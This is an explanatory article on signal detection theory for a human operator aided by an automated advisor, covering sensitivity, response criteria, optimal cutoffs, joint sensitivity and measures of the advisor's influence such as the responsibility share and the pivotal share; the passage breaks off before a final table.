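# How the detection sensitivities of a human operator and an automated advisor determine who influences the final decision

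## What do sensitivity and response criterion measure in a person and in a machine?

Signal detection theory describes mathematically how people and machines sort cases into two classes when the evidence is uncertain. Psychologists first used it to study perception, and researchers later applied it to medical diagnosis, lie detection, recognition memory and industrial inspection. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) applied it to automated factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automated monitor and a person both watch a process and the monitor alerts the person.

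The simplest version of that arrangement has one human operator, one automated advisor and one yes-or-no decision. Each case is either a signal (a defect, a tumour, a threat) or noise, meaning anything harmless that might pass for a signal. The operator examines the case, and the advisor classifies the same case and reports either "signal" or "noise". The operator then makes the final decision, and so formally controls every outcome. How much the advisor's verdict influences that decision depends on how well each of the two can tell signals from noise, and on how readily each responds "signal". Signal detection theory measures these two properties separately, using the same scales for a person and a machine.

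### Two overlapping distributions

The theory assumes that a detector reduces everything it picks up about a case to a single quantity, the evidence. This might be the apparent length of a part for an inspector, the look of a shadow for a radiologist, or the computed score for a classifier. Signals tend to produce higher values than noise, but the two sets of values overlap because cases vary and because sensors and nervous systems add their own fluctuations. A middling value could therefore have come from either.

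*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses the most common form of signal detection theory, the equal-variance Gaussian model. In this model, the values produced by noise and by signals each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is −d′/2 for noise and +d′/2 for signals, so the distance between them is d′ (read "d-prime"), the detection sensitivity. At d′ = 0 the two curves coincide and the detector cannot tell signals from noise. The curves share 62% of their area at d′ = 1 and 25% at d′ = 2.3.

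To get from evidence to a response, the detector compares the evidence with a cutoff, c, and responds "signal" when the evidence lies above it. Four outcomes are possible. A signal above the cutoff is a hit and one below it a miss; noise above the cutoff is a false alarm and noise below it a correct rejection. Hits and misses together make up all the signals, and false alarms and correct rejections all the noise, so two figures describe the performance completely: the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Each is the area under one of the curves to the right of the cutoff:

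H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

The response criterion, β, fixes where the cutoff lies. At any value of the evidence one can divide the height of the signal curve by the height of the noise curve. This likelihood ratio equals 1 where the curves cross, halfway between the means, and rises steadily to the right. A detector with criterion β responds "signal" whenever the ratio exceeds β. In the Gaussian model the logarithm of the ratio at a point x is simply d′ times x, which gives

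c = ln β / d′

A criterion of β = 1 puts the cutoff at the midpoint. A lower value moves the cutoff to the left and makes the detector lenient, or more likely to respond "signal", while a higher value makes it strict. Because d′ is in the denominator, a given departure from β = 1 moves the cutoff further for a poor detector than for a good one.

In practice one usually has the hit and false-alarm rates and wants the two properties behind them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Write z(H) for the point on a standard normal distribution below which a share H of the area lies, and z(F) likewise. Then

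d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

ln β = [z(F)² − z(H)²] / 2

In their worked example, the hit rate is 93.32% and the false-alarm rate is 30.85%. The corresponding z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.0, the cutoff lies half a standard deviation to the left of the midpoint, and β is 0.37. This detector distinguishes signal from noise fairly well, but it is distinctly lenient, since it responds "signal" even to some evidence that noise is more than twice as likely as a signal to produce.

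### Why the percentage of correct answers misleads

The percentage of correct answers depends on a person's cutoff as well as their ability. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates this with two hypothetical people who take a memory test, judging whether they have seen each face before. Half the faces are old and half are new. The first person is right about 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old, for an average of 74% correct. Their sensitivity, z(H) − z(F), is about the same, at roughly 2.0. The second person scores ten percentage points lower only because they answer "old" on weaker evidence, with a cutoff one standard deviation below the midpoint.

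Prevalence, the share of cases that are signals, further distorts the count of correct answers. If one case in a hundred is a signal, a device that always returns "noise" is right 99% of the time, even though its d′ is zero.

Confusing sensitivity with response criterion has caused practical problems. Stanislaw and Todorov recall a 1949 presidential address to the Radiological Society of North America, in which the speaker noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The profession found this disturbing until it learned that different criteria were partly responsible. Two radiologists with equal sensitivity will still disagree about borderline films if one needs less evidence to call a shadow suspicious.

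### Where the criterion should stand

A detector's sensitivity leaves open what criterion it should use. That depends on prevalence, P, and on the payoffs: the values V of a hit (V_TP, for true positive), a miss (V_FN, false negative), a false alarm (V_FP, false positive) and a correct rejection (V_TN, true negative). Suppose that, after seeing the evidence, the probability of a signal is p. Someone who wants the highest average payoff should respond "signal" when

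p × V_TP + (1 − p) × V_FP > p × V_FN + (1 − p) × V_TN

Collecting terms turns this into a condition on the odds of a signal:

p / (1 − p) > (V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)

By Bayes' rule those odds equal the odds before any evidence, P/(1 − P), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Dividing both sides by the earlier odds leaves the likelihood ratio alone on the left, and the value it has to exceed is the optimal criterion:

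β* = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)]

The first factor grows as signals become rarer, which calls for a stricter criterion. The second is the gain from handling noise correctly divided by the gain from handling a signal correctly. When a miss would have serious consequences, the denominator is larger and a more lenient criterion is better. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, describe a person who plays music while expecting an important telephone call. That person would rather pick up a phone that has not rung than miss the call, and so sets a low criterion.

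The formula does not include sensitivity, so a good detector and a poor one that face the same prevalence and payoffs should require the same likelihood ratio. The cutoffs that correspond to that ratio will differ unless the ratio is 1.

### An inspection task with known values

In a laboratory, all of these quantities can have known values. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses a simplified factory inspection task in which the operator accepts or rejects items, 40% of which are defective. Each item appears on a screen as a rectangle, and defective items tend to be longer than intact ones. A small square above the rectangle shows the advisor's classification, red for defective and green for intact. The operator earns 1 point for every correct decision, loses 1 for rejecting an intact item and loses 2 for accepting a defective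 one, because shipping a defect is worse for the factory than scrapping a good part.

With these figures the optimal criterion for an operator working alone is (0.6/0.4) × (2/3) = 1. Defects are the rarer case, which argues for strictness, but they are also the costlier ones to get wrong, and the two considerations cancel exactly. One can check the result without the formula. An operator who rejected every item unseen would lose 0.2 points per item on average, and so would one who accepted every item unseen. Neither response starts with an advantage, so the cutoff belongs where the curves cross. (A verdict from the advisor changes the odds, and with them the best cutoff.)

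Douer and Meyer also gave the advisor a criterion of 1, the same as the operator's, because the two share payoffs and assume the same prevalence. Each has a d′ of either 1 or 2.3, which makes four pairings. With the cutoff at zero, the formulas above give an advisor with d′ = 1 a hit rate of Φ(0.5), or 69%, and a false-alarm rate of 31%. An advisor with d′ = 2.3 has a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 13%.

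A second experiment included an advisor with the higher sensitivity and a criterion of only 0.03, which a designer might choose if especially worried about missed defects. The table compares the three. Its last two columns, calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates, show what would happen if the operator always followed the advisor's verdict.

| Advisor's d′ | Criterion β | Cutoff | Hits | False alarms | Correct | Points per item |
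|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 0.26 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0 | 87% | 13% | 87% | 0.70 |
| 2.3 | 0.03 | −1.52 | 99.6% | 65% | 61% | 0.22 |

The lenient advisor misses almost nothing but flags about two-thirds of the good items. It ranks below the advisor with d′ = 1 on both percentage correct and points, although it tells defective items from intact ones exactly as well as the best advisor in the table. A factory that chose between these two advisors on percentage correct would buy the less sensitive one, when it could have bought the more sensitive one and adjusted its threshold.

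Prevalence matters just as much in this task. If the payoffs stay the same and the share of defective items falls from 40% to 20%, the optimal criterion rises to about 2.7. Douer and Meyer used the same value in their earlier paper for a weapon system whose targets made up a fifth of all the objects it detected. For an unaided inspector with d′ = 1, the cutoff moves up by almost a full standard deviation, hits fall from 69% to 32%, and false alarms fall from 31% to 7%. An inspector with d′ = 2.3 moves the cutoff less than half as far and still catches 77% of the defects. No other cutoff would score better for the weaker inspector under these payoffs, although someone who saw only the hit rate might suspect negligence.

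### The same numbers from different places

The same measure of sensitivity, d′, applies to both the person and the machine. O'Brien and Feldman describe an experiment in which people read four gauges to decide whether a system was running normally or malfunctioning. Readings averaged 3 in normal running and 4 in a malfunction, with a standard deviation of 1.54, so each gauge had a d′ of 1/1.54, or 0.65. An automated expert judged the same system, and the experimenters changed the spread of the values behind its advice to set its d′ at four levels, from 0.19, which is nearly useless, to 2.77, which is far better than the gauges.

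Somebody chooses a machine's criterion, and its owner can change it without changing the machine's sensitivity. Douer and Meyer point out that this choice may reflect the payoffs of the designers or of the organisation that deploys the system, rather than the operator's. Nobody can directly read a person's evidence or criterion, so an observer has to infer both from hits and false alarms. Instructions, incentives and expectations can all shift a person's criterion.

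Estimates from a short session are rough. In the inspection task, a block of 50 items contains 20 defective ones. Catching 18 of them instead of 17 raises an operator's measured d′ by about a quarter of a point. An operator who catches all 20 has a hit rate of 1, which has no finite z-score. A common correction, which Stanislaw and Todorov use in their examples, replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of defective items, giving 0.975 here. An engineer can largely avoid these problems with a machine by testing it on thousands of recorded items.

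### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that the signal and noise distributions have equal spread. Wixted notes that real data often depart from this, and then d′ changes when only the criterion has moved, although it is meant to measure sensitivity alone. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot reveal this problem, because some d′ and some β will always reproduce the pair exactly. In the test Stanislaw and Todorov describe, people rate their confidence on a scale, each step serves as a separate cutoff, and the investigator plots z(H) against z(F) for all of them. The slope of the line equals the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the signals, so a slope of 1 supports the assumption. For a machine that records its scores, sliding the threshold produces the same plot.

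Abilities also have to stay constant. Douer and Meyer allowed for learning by giving participants 50 practice trials before the 50 that counted, and kept the session short to avoid fatigue. Real inspectors work whole shifts, and according to Stanislaw and Todorov, they often detect fewer faulty items as the shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain how to distinguish a change in criterion from a decline in sensitivity. If sensitivity declines, hits fall and false alarms rise, whereas under a stricter criterion both fall. When false alarms are close to zero from the start, they can hardly fall further, and the two explanations become indistinguishable. Many classic studies of sustained attention had this defect, so their falling detection rates are weak evidence that people's sensitivity declines on a long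 watch.

The last assumption is that the operator's and the advisor's evidence is independent once the true state of the case is given. This means that, among defective items, those that happen to look intact to the operator are no more likely than the others to get a green light from the advisor. The two will still agree more often than chance, since both track the same truth. Douer and Meyer suggest that independence may hold when the two observe different physical properties, such as an object's optical and electromagnetic signatures. It is much harder to defend when both work from the same image.

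## How should an operator combine their own evidence with the advisor's verdict?

If the two sets of evidence are independent in this sense, the advisor's verdict only changes the odds that the item is a signal. The share of defective items is higher than the overall 40% among those with a red light and lower among those with a green light. The inspector should therefore judge an item's length as before, but use a shorter cutoff for rejecting it after a red light than after a green one.

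In the contingent criterion model (Robinson and Sorkin, 1985), the operator sets a response criterion after receiving the advisor's verdict, lenient if the verdict is "signal" and strict if it is "noise", and then compares their own evidence with that criterion. The operator's sensitivity does not change. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes this model as the usual account of how people use two-valued advice.

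### From the verdict to the cutoff

Of 1,000 items in the inspection task, 400 are defective and 600 are intact. The weaker of the two advisors, with a d′ of 1, shows a red light for 277 of the defective items and 185 of the intact ones. The probability of a defect is therefore 60% after a red light (277 of 462) and 23% after a green light. With the more sensitive advisor, whose d′ is 2.3, these probabilities are 82% and 9%.

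The operator can now replace the prevalence with the new probability in the formula for the optimal criterion. The payoffs have not changed, so their ratio is still 2/3. After a red light from the weaker advisor, the optimal criterion is (0.401/0.599) × (2/3), or 0.45, and after a green light it is (0.771/0.229) × (2/3), or 2.24. Without advice, it was 1.

There is a shorter route to the same numbers. By Bayes' rule, a verdict multiplies the odds of a signal by its own likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that verdict for a signal divided by its probability for noise. If H_adv and F_adv are the advisor's hit and false-alarm rates, the two criteria are

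β_red = β* × F_adv / H_adv

β_green = β* × (1 − F_adv) / (1 − H_adv)

where β* is the best criterion without advice. Taking logarithms and dividing by the operator's sensitivity, d′_op, gives the cutoffs on the operator's own evidence:

c_red = [ln β* − ln(H_adv / F_adv)] / d′_op

c_green = [ln β* + ln((1 − F_adv) / (1 − H_adv))] / d′_op

In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) work through a case in which β* is not 1. Signals and noise are equally common, a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, and both detectors have a d′ of 1. Without the advisor, the operator should set the cutoff at ln 0.5, or −0.69. The advisor is somewhat lenient, with a cutoff of −0.3, giving it a hit rate of 79% and a false-alarm rate of 42%. An alert should move the operator's cutoff down to −1.32, and the absence of an alert should move it up to 0.31.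 The upward step is larger because an advisor that gives alerts freely provides stronger evidence when it gives none.

The inspection task is simpler because ln β* is zero and the advisor is as likely to be right about intact items as about defective ones. The two cutoffs are therefore symmetric about the midpoint, at ±ln(H_adv/F_adv)/d′_op. The cutoffs for the four pairings of operator and advisor are as follows.

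| Operator's d′ | Advisor's d′ | ln(H_adv/F_adv) | Cutoff after red | Cutoff after green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.81 | +0.81 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.95 | −1.95 | +1.95 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.95 | −0.85 | +0.85 |

In the second row, the operator has a d′ of 1, and intact items produce evidence of −0.5 on average. After a red light from the more sensitive advisor, the operator should accept only items whose evidence falls below −1.95, so they should reject even an item whose evidence is typical of intact items. Only about 7% of intact items look good enough to accept despite the red light. In the third row, the sensitivities are reversed. Intact items average −1.15, well below the cutoff of −0.35, and the operator should overrule 79% of the red lights on intact items.

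### How each sensitivity enters

The advisor's sensitivity enters the calculation only through ln(H_adv/F_adv), the amount that a verdict adds to or subtracts from the log odds. In this task, that amount is almost proportional to the advisor's d′, ranging from 0.80 to 0.88 times d′ for any d′ up to 3.

The operator's sensitivity is in the denominator because evidence of x contributes d′_op × x to the log odds. For an operator with a d′ of 1, a reading half a unit below the midpoint contributes −0.5, which is too little to cancel the 0.81 contributed by a red light. With a d′ of 2.3, the same reading contributes −1.15, which is enough. A more sensitive operator should therefore move their cutoff less in response to the same verdict, because a smaller change in their own evidence can offset it.

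Meyer and Kuchar state that the optimal difference between the two settings depends only on the advisor, not on the operator's sensitivity or the payoffs. This is true of the difference in ln β, which is 1.61 for any operator paired with the weaker advisor. But the distance between the cutoffs also depends on the operator's sensitivity. It is 1.61 for an operator with a d′ of 1 and 0.70 for one with a d′ of 2.3.

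To set these cutoffs, an operator must know the advisor's hit and false-alarm rates. Douer and Meyer assume that the ideal operator knows them, though not whether any particular verdict is correct. A rule of thumb such as "six red lights in ten are right" is a poor substitute because it holds only at one prevalence of defects. If the share of defective items fell to 20% and nobody adjusted the advisor, only 36% of the weaker advisor's red lights would be right, although a red light would still multiply the odds of a defect by 2.24. According to the earlier research that *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) set out to test, real operators move their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough.

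### What the pair can achieve

Once the cutoffs are in place, the performance of the pair follows from the formulas for a single detector. The operator's hits come from two groups of defective items, those with a red light and those with a green one, and a different cutoff applies to each. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement from the American Psychological Association, gives the sums:

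H_joint = H_adv × Φ(d′_op/2 − c_red) + (1 − H_adv) × Φ(d′_op/2 − c_green)

F_joint = F_adv × Φ(−d′_op/2 − c_red) + (1 − F_adv) × Φ(−d′_op/2 − c_green)

The joint sensitivity is then z(H_joint) − z(F_joint), the d′ of a single detector with the same hit and false-alarm rates as the pair.

When operator and advisor both have a d′ of 1, the advisor gives 69% of defective items a red light, and the operator rejects 90% of those. The operator also rejects 38% of the remaining 31%, which get a green light, so the overall hit rate is 74%. The false-alarm rate is 26%, and the joint sensitivity is 1.30. Either alone would classify 69% of items correctly, so together they get about 50 more items right in every 1,000.

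Combining evidence helps much less when the operator and advisor differ in sensitivity. An operator with a d′ of 1 who makes perfect use of an advisor with a d′ of 2.3 reaches a joint sensitivity of 2.33 and decides 87.8% of items correctly. The advisor alone gets 87.5% right, so the operator's inspection adds only three correct decisions per thousand items. If the operator has the d′ of 2.3 and the advisor the d′ of 1, the joint sensitivity is 2.44 and the operator decides 88.8% correctly. When both have a d′ of 2.3, the pair reaches 2.99 and 93.2%. Meyer and Kuchar found the same pattern over a wider range. For an operator with a d′ of 1, an advisor with a d′ of 0.5 raises the joint sensitivity only to about 1.08, and one with a d′ of 2 raises it to about 2.06, hardly more than the advisor achieves alone.

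These gains depend on the operator's evidence varying in strength. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, consider a group whose members vote yes or no independently on a question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. The best rule weights each member's vote in proportion to log[p/(1 − p)], where p is their probability of being right. For an advisor that is equally accurate on signals and noise, p is the hit rate and 1 − p the false-alarm rate, so this is the same ln(H_adv/F_adv) as before. If the inspector also reduced their impression of the item to a yes-or-no vote, the voter with the greater weight would win every disagreement, and the pair would do no better than its more accurate member. An inspector who takes the strength of their impression into account can do better, because only strong impressions then overrule the light. Meyer and Kuchar cite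 a similar general result, that if everyone uses their information optimally, a chain whose last member sees both fresh evidence and the previous verdict never does worse than separate decisions combined afterwards.

The equations use the same d′_op for items with red and green lights, which may be too simple. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which people's sensitivity seemed to depend on whether there had been an alert, perhaps because an alert made them look more carefully. If sensitivity does depend on the verdict, the equations need a separate operator sensitivity for each verdict, because the verdict affects the quality of the operator's evidence as well as the cutoff.

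### When the advisor reports its evidence in full

The ideal combination would be easier to describe if the operator could see the advisor's score itself, rather than just a red or green light showing which side of the threshold the score falls on.

Likelihood ratios from independent sources multiply, so their logarithms, each d′ times the evidence, add. With x_op for the operator's evidence and x_adv for the advisor's score, the combined evidence is

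d′_op × x_op + d′_adv × x_adv

and the operator should respond "signal" whenever this sum exceeds ln β*. Each source gets a weight equal to its own sensitivity. An inspector with a d′ of 1 should count each unit of the more sensitive advisor's score 2.3 times as heavily as a unit of their own evidence.

The joint sensitivity follows in a few lines. On a defective item, x_op averages d′_op/2 and x_adv averages d′_adv/2. After weighting, the sum averages (d′_op² + d′_adv²)/2. On an intact item it averages the same amount below zero, so the two means are d′_op² + d′_adv² apart. Each source has a standard deviation of 1 before weighting, and the variances of independent sources add, so the variance of the sum is also d′_op² + d′_adv². Dividing the distance between the means by the standard deviation gives

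joint sensitivity = √(d′_op² + d′_adv²)

Meyer and Kuchar credit this rule to a 1964 paper by Pollack and Madans. Two detectors that each have a d′ of 1 reach a combined d′ of 1.41, and detectors with d′ of 1 and 2.3 reach 2.51, whichever of them is the human. No method of combining two independent sources can achieve a higher sensitivity. If the operator and advisor share some of their errors, they usually gain less, because some of their evidence overlaps.

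The correct weights matter most when the sensitivities are far apart. An operator who weighted both sources equally in the unequal pairing would reach a sensitivity of only (1 + 2.3)/√2, or 2.33, by a formula in Bartlett and McCarley, which is barely above the advisor's own 2.3.

Because the squares simply add up, one can also divide the joint result between the two. The advisor's part of the squared joint sensitivity is

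d′_adv² / (d′_op² + d′_adv²) = R² / (1 + R²)

where R is the sensitivity ratio, the advisor's d′ divided by the operator's. The advisor's part is 50% when the two are equally sensitive, 84% when the advisor's d′ is 2.3 times the operator's, and 16% when the operator's is 2.3 times the advisor's. Only the ratio matters here. An operator with a d′ of 0.5 and an advisor with 1.15 divide their much poorer joint performance in the same proportions as a pair with 1 and 2.3.

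Among items of the same kind, all defective or all intact, the fraction is also the share of the variance in the weighted sum that comes from the advisor's score. Variance grows with the square of the weight, so weights in a ratio of 2.3 to 1 give contributions to the variance in a ratio of 5.3 to 1.

### What a red or green light leaves out

A threshold discards the difference between a borderline case and a clear one. If the more sensitive advisor scores one item at 0.1, barely above its threshold of zero, and another at 2, the first score should add 0.23 to the log odds of a defect and the second should add 4.6. An operator who sees only a red light adds 1.95 for both. If that operator has a d′ of 1, they then defer far too much to the advisor on the first item, where their own impression ought to decide, and slightly too little on the second.

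This does not reduce the advisor's own d′. It is still 2.3 when computed from the hits and false alarms of the red and green lights, because a detector working alone must eventually turn its score into a yes or a no. The loss appears only when an operator combines the verdict with their own evidence. For an operator with a d′ of 1, a yes-or-no verdict from an equally sensitive advisor helps as much as a full score from an advisor with a d′ of 0.83.

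To find out how large the loss is in general, Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible joint sensitivity for many combinations of operator and advisor. For each one they varied the advisor's cutoff, adjusted the operator's two cutoffs to suit, and kept the highest result. They then looked for a simple expression that would fit the results. Starting from the sum of squares, they subtracted a multiple of the product of the two sensitivities and found that a multiple of 0.3024 worked best, accounting for 99.7% of the variance. Rounded off, the formula is

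joint sensitivity ≈ √(d′_op² + d′_adv² − 0.3 × d′_op × d′_adv)

For two detectors with a d′ of 1 this gives √1.7, or 1.30. For two with a d′ of 2.3 it gives 3.00, where the exact equations give 2.99. (In their 2019 paper on the inspection task, Douer and Meyer print the formula with the last product squared. That must be a slip: it would put the second pair at 1.48, well below what either member achieves alone, while their own table has 3.0.)

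| Operator's d′ | Advisor's d′ | Joint d′ with red or green, exact | Joint d′ with red or green, by the formula | Joint d′ with the full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.33 | 2.37 | 2.51 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 2.44 | 2.37 | 2.51 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.25 |

The two middle rows contain the same pair of sensitivities in opposite roles. When the advisor passes on its full score, it makes no difference which member is the operator, but with a two-valued verdict the pair does better if the more sensitive member makes the final decision. Reducing the advisor's evidence to two values removes detail, and the pair loses less if that evidence was poor to begin with.

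A weak operator loses the most when the advisor shows only a red or green light instead of its full score. Working with an advisor whose d′ is 2.3, an operator with a d′ of 1 who saw the full score could get about 20 more items right in every 1,000 than the advisor alone. With only the light, the gain is three items. Such an operator can help mainly with the advisor's borderline cases, and the light does not show which cases those are.

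Meyer and Kuchar's formula treats the operator and the advisor alike, so it does not reflect the difference between the two middle rows. Its joint sensitivity is slightly too high when the advisor is the better detector and slightly too low when the operator is. If one sensitivity is less than 0.3 times the other, the formula also gives the pair a lower sensitivity than its better member has alone, although an ideal operator could always avoid that by ignoring the weaker source.

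The subtracted term also makes it harder to divide the result between operator and advisor. When the advisor gives a full score, each contributes the square of their own sensitivity, and the two squares add up to the total. When the advisor gives only a red or green light, the formula also subtracts a term that contains both sensitivities and can't be assigned to either one, so R²/(1 + R²) no longer gives the advisor's share.

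## How can the advisor's influence on the final decision be measured?

Researchers can also measure the advisor's influence from the operator's decisions. They can test how well the advisor's verdict predicts the final action, or work out how often the opposite verdict would have changed that action. The two measures give quite different results for an operator who ignores the advisor.

### Entropy and the responsibility share

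The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model of Douer and Meyer takes the predictive approach. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. An outcome with probability p conveys log₂(1/p) bits of information when it occurs, so rare outcomes convey more than common ones. The entropy of a variable X is the average over all its possible outcomes:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

H denotes entropy when followed by a variable in brackets, and still denotes the hit rate elsewhere. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If an inspector rejects nine items in ten, their next decision has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess it. If they reject everything, the entropy is zero.

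Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. To find it, one calculates the entropy of X separately for each value of Y and averages the results, weighting each by how often that value occurs. In the inspection task, X is the operator's action and Y is the advisor's verdict. The responsibility share is the fraction of the uncertainty about the action that remains once the verdict is known:

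responsibility share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of the four possible combinations of verdict and action. (In their paper on the inspection task, Douer and Meyer print H(X) instead of H(Y) after the minus sign, but their earlier paper has the correct version.) A high share means the operator contributes a lot. An operator who rejects every red item and accepts every green one has a share of 0, and an operator whose actions are statistically independent of the lights has a share of 1.

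Suppose the operator and the advisor both have a d′ of 1 and the operator uses the optimal cutoffs of −0.81 and +0.81. Out of 1,000 items, the verdicts and actions combine as follows.

| Verdict | Operator rejects | Operator accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 365 | 97 | 462 |
| Green | 86 | 452 | 538 |
| Total | 451 | 549 | 1,000 |

The advisor shows a red light for 46% of items. The operator rejects 79% of these and 16% of the green ones, which gives entropies of 0.740 and 0.636 bits. Their average, weighted by how often each light appears, is H(X|Y), or 0.684 bits. The operator rejects 45% of all items, so H(X), the entropy when the light is not known, is 0.993 bits. The responsibility share is 0.684/0.993, or 69%.

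Knowing the verdict removes the other 31% of the uncertainty. Statisticians call this proportion Theil's uncertainty coefficient. It is not the share of cases that the advisor decides. A red light raises the probability of rejection from 45% to 79%. This is a large change in behaviour, but a decision that goes one way 79% of the time is still hard to predict.

A factory can calculate the responsibility share using only a log of the advisor's verdicts and the operator's actions, without finding out which items were really defective or what the operator saw. The log has to come from a period in which the operator, the advisor and the mix of items stay much the same. If people are still learning, Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result settles down. Short logs also introduce a small error. In a block of 50 items, chance patterns alone lower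 the share of a truly independent operator by more than one percentage point on average.

### How often the verdict decides the case

The pivotal share is the fraction of cases in which reversing the advisor's verdict would reverse the final action, if the operator's own evidence stayed the same. A high pivotal share means the advisor has a lot of influence, which is the opposite of what a high responsibility share means.

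In the example, the operator rejects an item whose evidence is above +0.81 even if the light is green, and accepts one below −0.81 even if the light is red. Between these cutoffs, the action follows the light. The pivotal share is therefore the probability that the operator's evidence lies between the two cutoffs. For a defective item, which has average evidence of 0.5, this is

Φ(0.81 − 0.5) − Φ(−0.81 − 0.5) = 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52

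The probability is the same for an intact item by symmetry, so the advisor's verdict is pivotal in 52% of all cases. This figure is calculated from the standard Gaussian model; Douer and Meyer do not use this measure.

Douer and Meyer do discuss a related idea, Chockler and Halpern's 2004 model for assigning responsibility for a known outcome. In that model, an agent's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's action decisive. If a motion passes by six votes to five, each supporter is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If it passes by eleven to zero, five other votes would have to change first, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. They object that the model is deterministic and applies to one known set of actions, whereas a designer needs an average over future cases. The pivotal share provides such an average,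 although it counts only cases in which the verdict was decisive without any other changes.

An experimenter could estimate the pivotal share without knowing the cutoffs by choosing the colour of the light at random. Under the standard model, the operator would reject 73% of items shown with a red light and 21% of those shown with a green one, and the difference, 52 percentage points, is the pivotal share. For this to work, the operator must still treat the lights as genuine and never respond to them in reverse, by accepting an item because its light is red or rejecting it because its light is green. With genuine verdicts, the gap is wider, at 63 points (79% against 16%), because items with red lights are defective more often and the operator can partly tell this without the light.

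### Cutoffs, agreement and switching

The cutoff difference is the distance between the operator's cutoffs after a green and a red light, and is 1.61 in the example. An investigator measures it by calculating the operator's hit and false-alarm rates separately for red and green lights and converting each pair into a cutoff. It has the advantage of being zero for anyone who ignores the advisor, but it is a distance on the scale of evidence and doesn't show how many items fall between the two cutoffs.

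Douer and Meyer add that the difference between the operator's two cutoffs does not reflect how often each verdict occurs. An operator with a d′ of 1 should use cutoffs of −0.4 and 4.6 with the lenient advisor in their second experiment, which has a d′ of 2.3 and a criterion of 0.03. The difference is 5.0, compared with an optimal 3.9 for an equally sensitive advisor with a criterion of 1. Yet the upper cutoff applies only when the lenient advisor shows a green light, which it does for about a fifth of the items, and fewer than three items in 1,000 give the operator evidence above 3. Moving the upper cutoff from 3 to 4.6 therefore changes almost no decisions, but it increases the measure by 1.6.

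Studies of advice from AI systems mostly use simpler measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such studies, describes two that often appear together. The agreement fraction is the percentage of final decisions that match the advice, and the switch fraction is the percentage of initial decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Neither measure shows whether following the advice was right.

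Agreement is a poor measure of influence because an operator and an advisor who are both right will agree even if the advice had no effect. Researchers therefore ask for a decision before they show the advice, as *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) explains. For numerical answers, they can also calculate the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's. Someone who first estimates 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 130 gives the advice a weight of 0.3. The inspection task requires a yes-or-no decision, so researchers can only count how often the operator switches answers after seeing the advice.

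Suppose the operator in the example first judges each item alone, with the cutoff at zero, and then sees the light. The operator initially disagrees with the advisor on 43% of items and switches on 57% of those, or 24% of all items. This is less than half the pivotal share. On another 28% of all items, the light agrees with the operator's first decision, but the opposite light would have changed it. Counting switches leaves out these items because the operator's answer stays the same.

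Asking for a first answer also alters a task like Douer and Meyer's, in which the light and the rectangle appeared together. Without a first answer, investigators can compare people who receive advice with a control group who don't, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) did for some of its data. If 40% of the control group disagreed with the AI about a case and only 30% of the advised group did, a quarter of the possible changes took place. The study set this share to zero when the advised group moved away from the AI's recommendation, so its averages leave out any influence in that direction.

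The switch rate also depends on what people know about the advisor. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports a lie-detection experiment in which participants switched to the AI's guess in about 21% of the cases where it differed from their own. When participants did not know how accurate the AI was, they switched at statistically equivalent rates with the low-, medium- and high-quality versions (22%, 24% and 25%). Those who did know switched more often with the high-quality version than with the other two. A more accurate advisor can therefore have the same measured influence as a less accurate one if the operator does not know their accuracy.

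### Agreement without influence

The overlap that makes agreement an unreliable measure of influence also affects the responsibility share. The operator and the advisor are trying to detect the same defects, so the advisor's verdict helps predict the operator's action even if the operator never looks at the light.

The responsibility share can fall below 100% even when the advisor has no influence, as with an operator who ignores the advisor and always uses a cutoff of zero. If the operator and the advisor both have a d′ of 1, the operator rejects 54% of the items with a red light and 40% of those with a green one. The advisor's verdict is then a weak predictor of the operator's decision, and the share is about 99%. If both have a d′ of 2.3, the operator rejects 74% of red items and 19% of green ones, and the share falls to 77%. The table, calculated from the standard model, compares these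 two operators with the one in the example.

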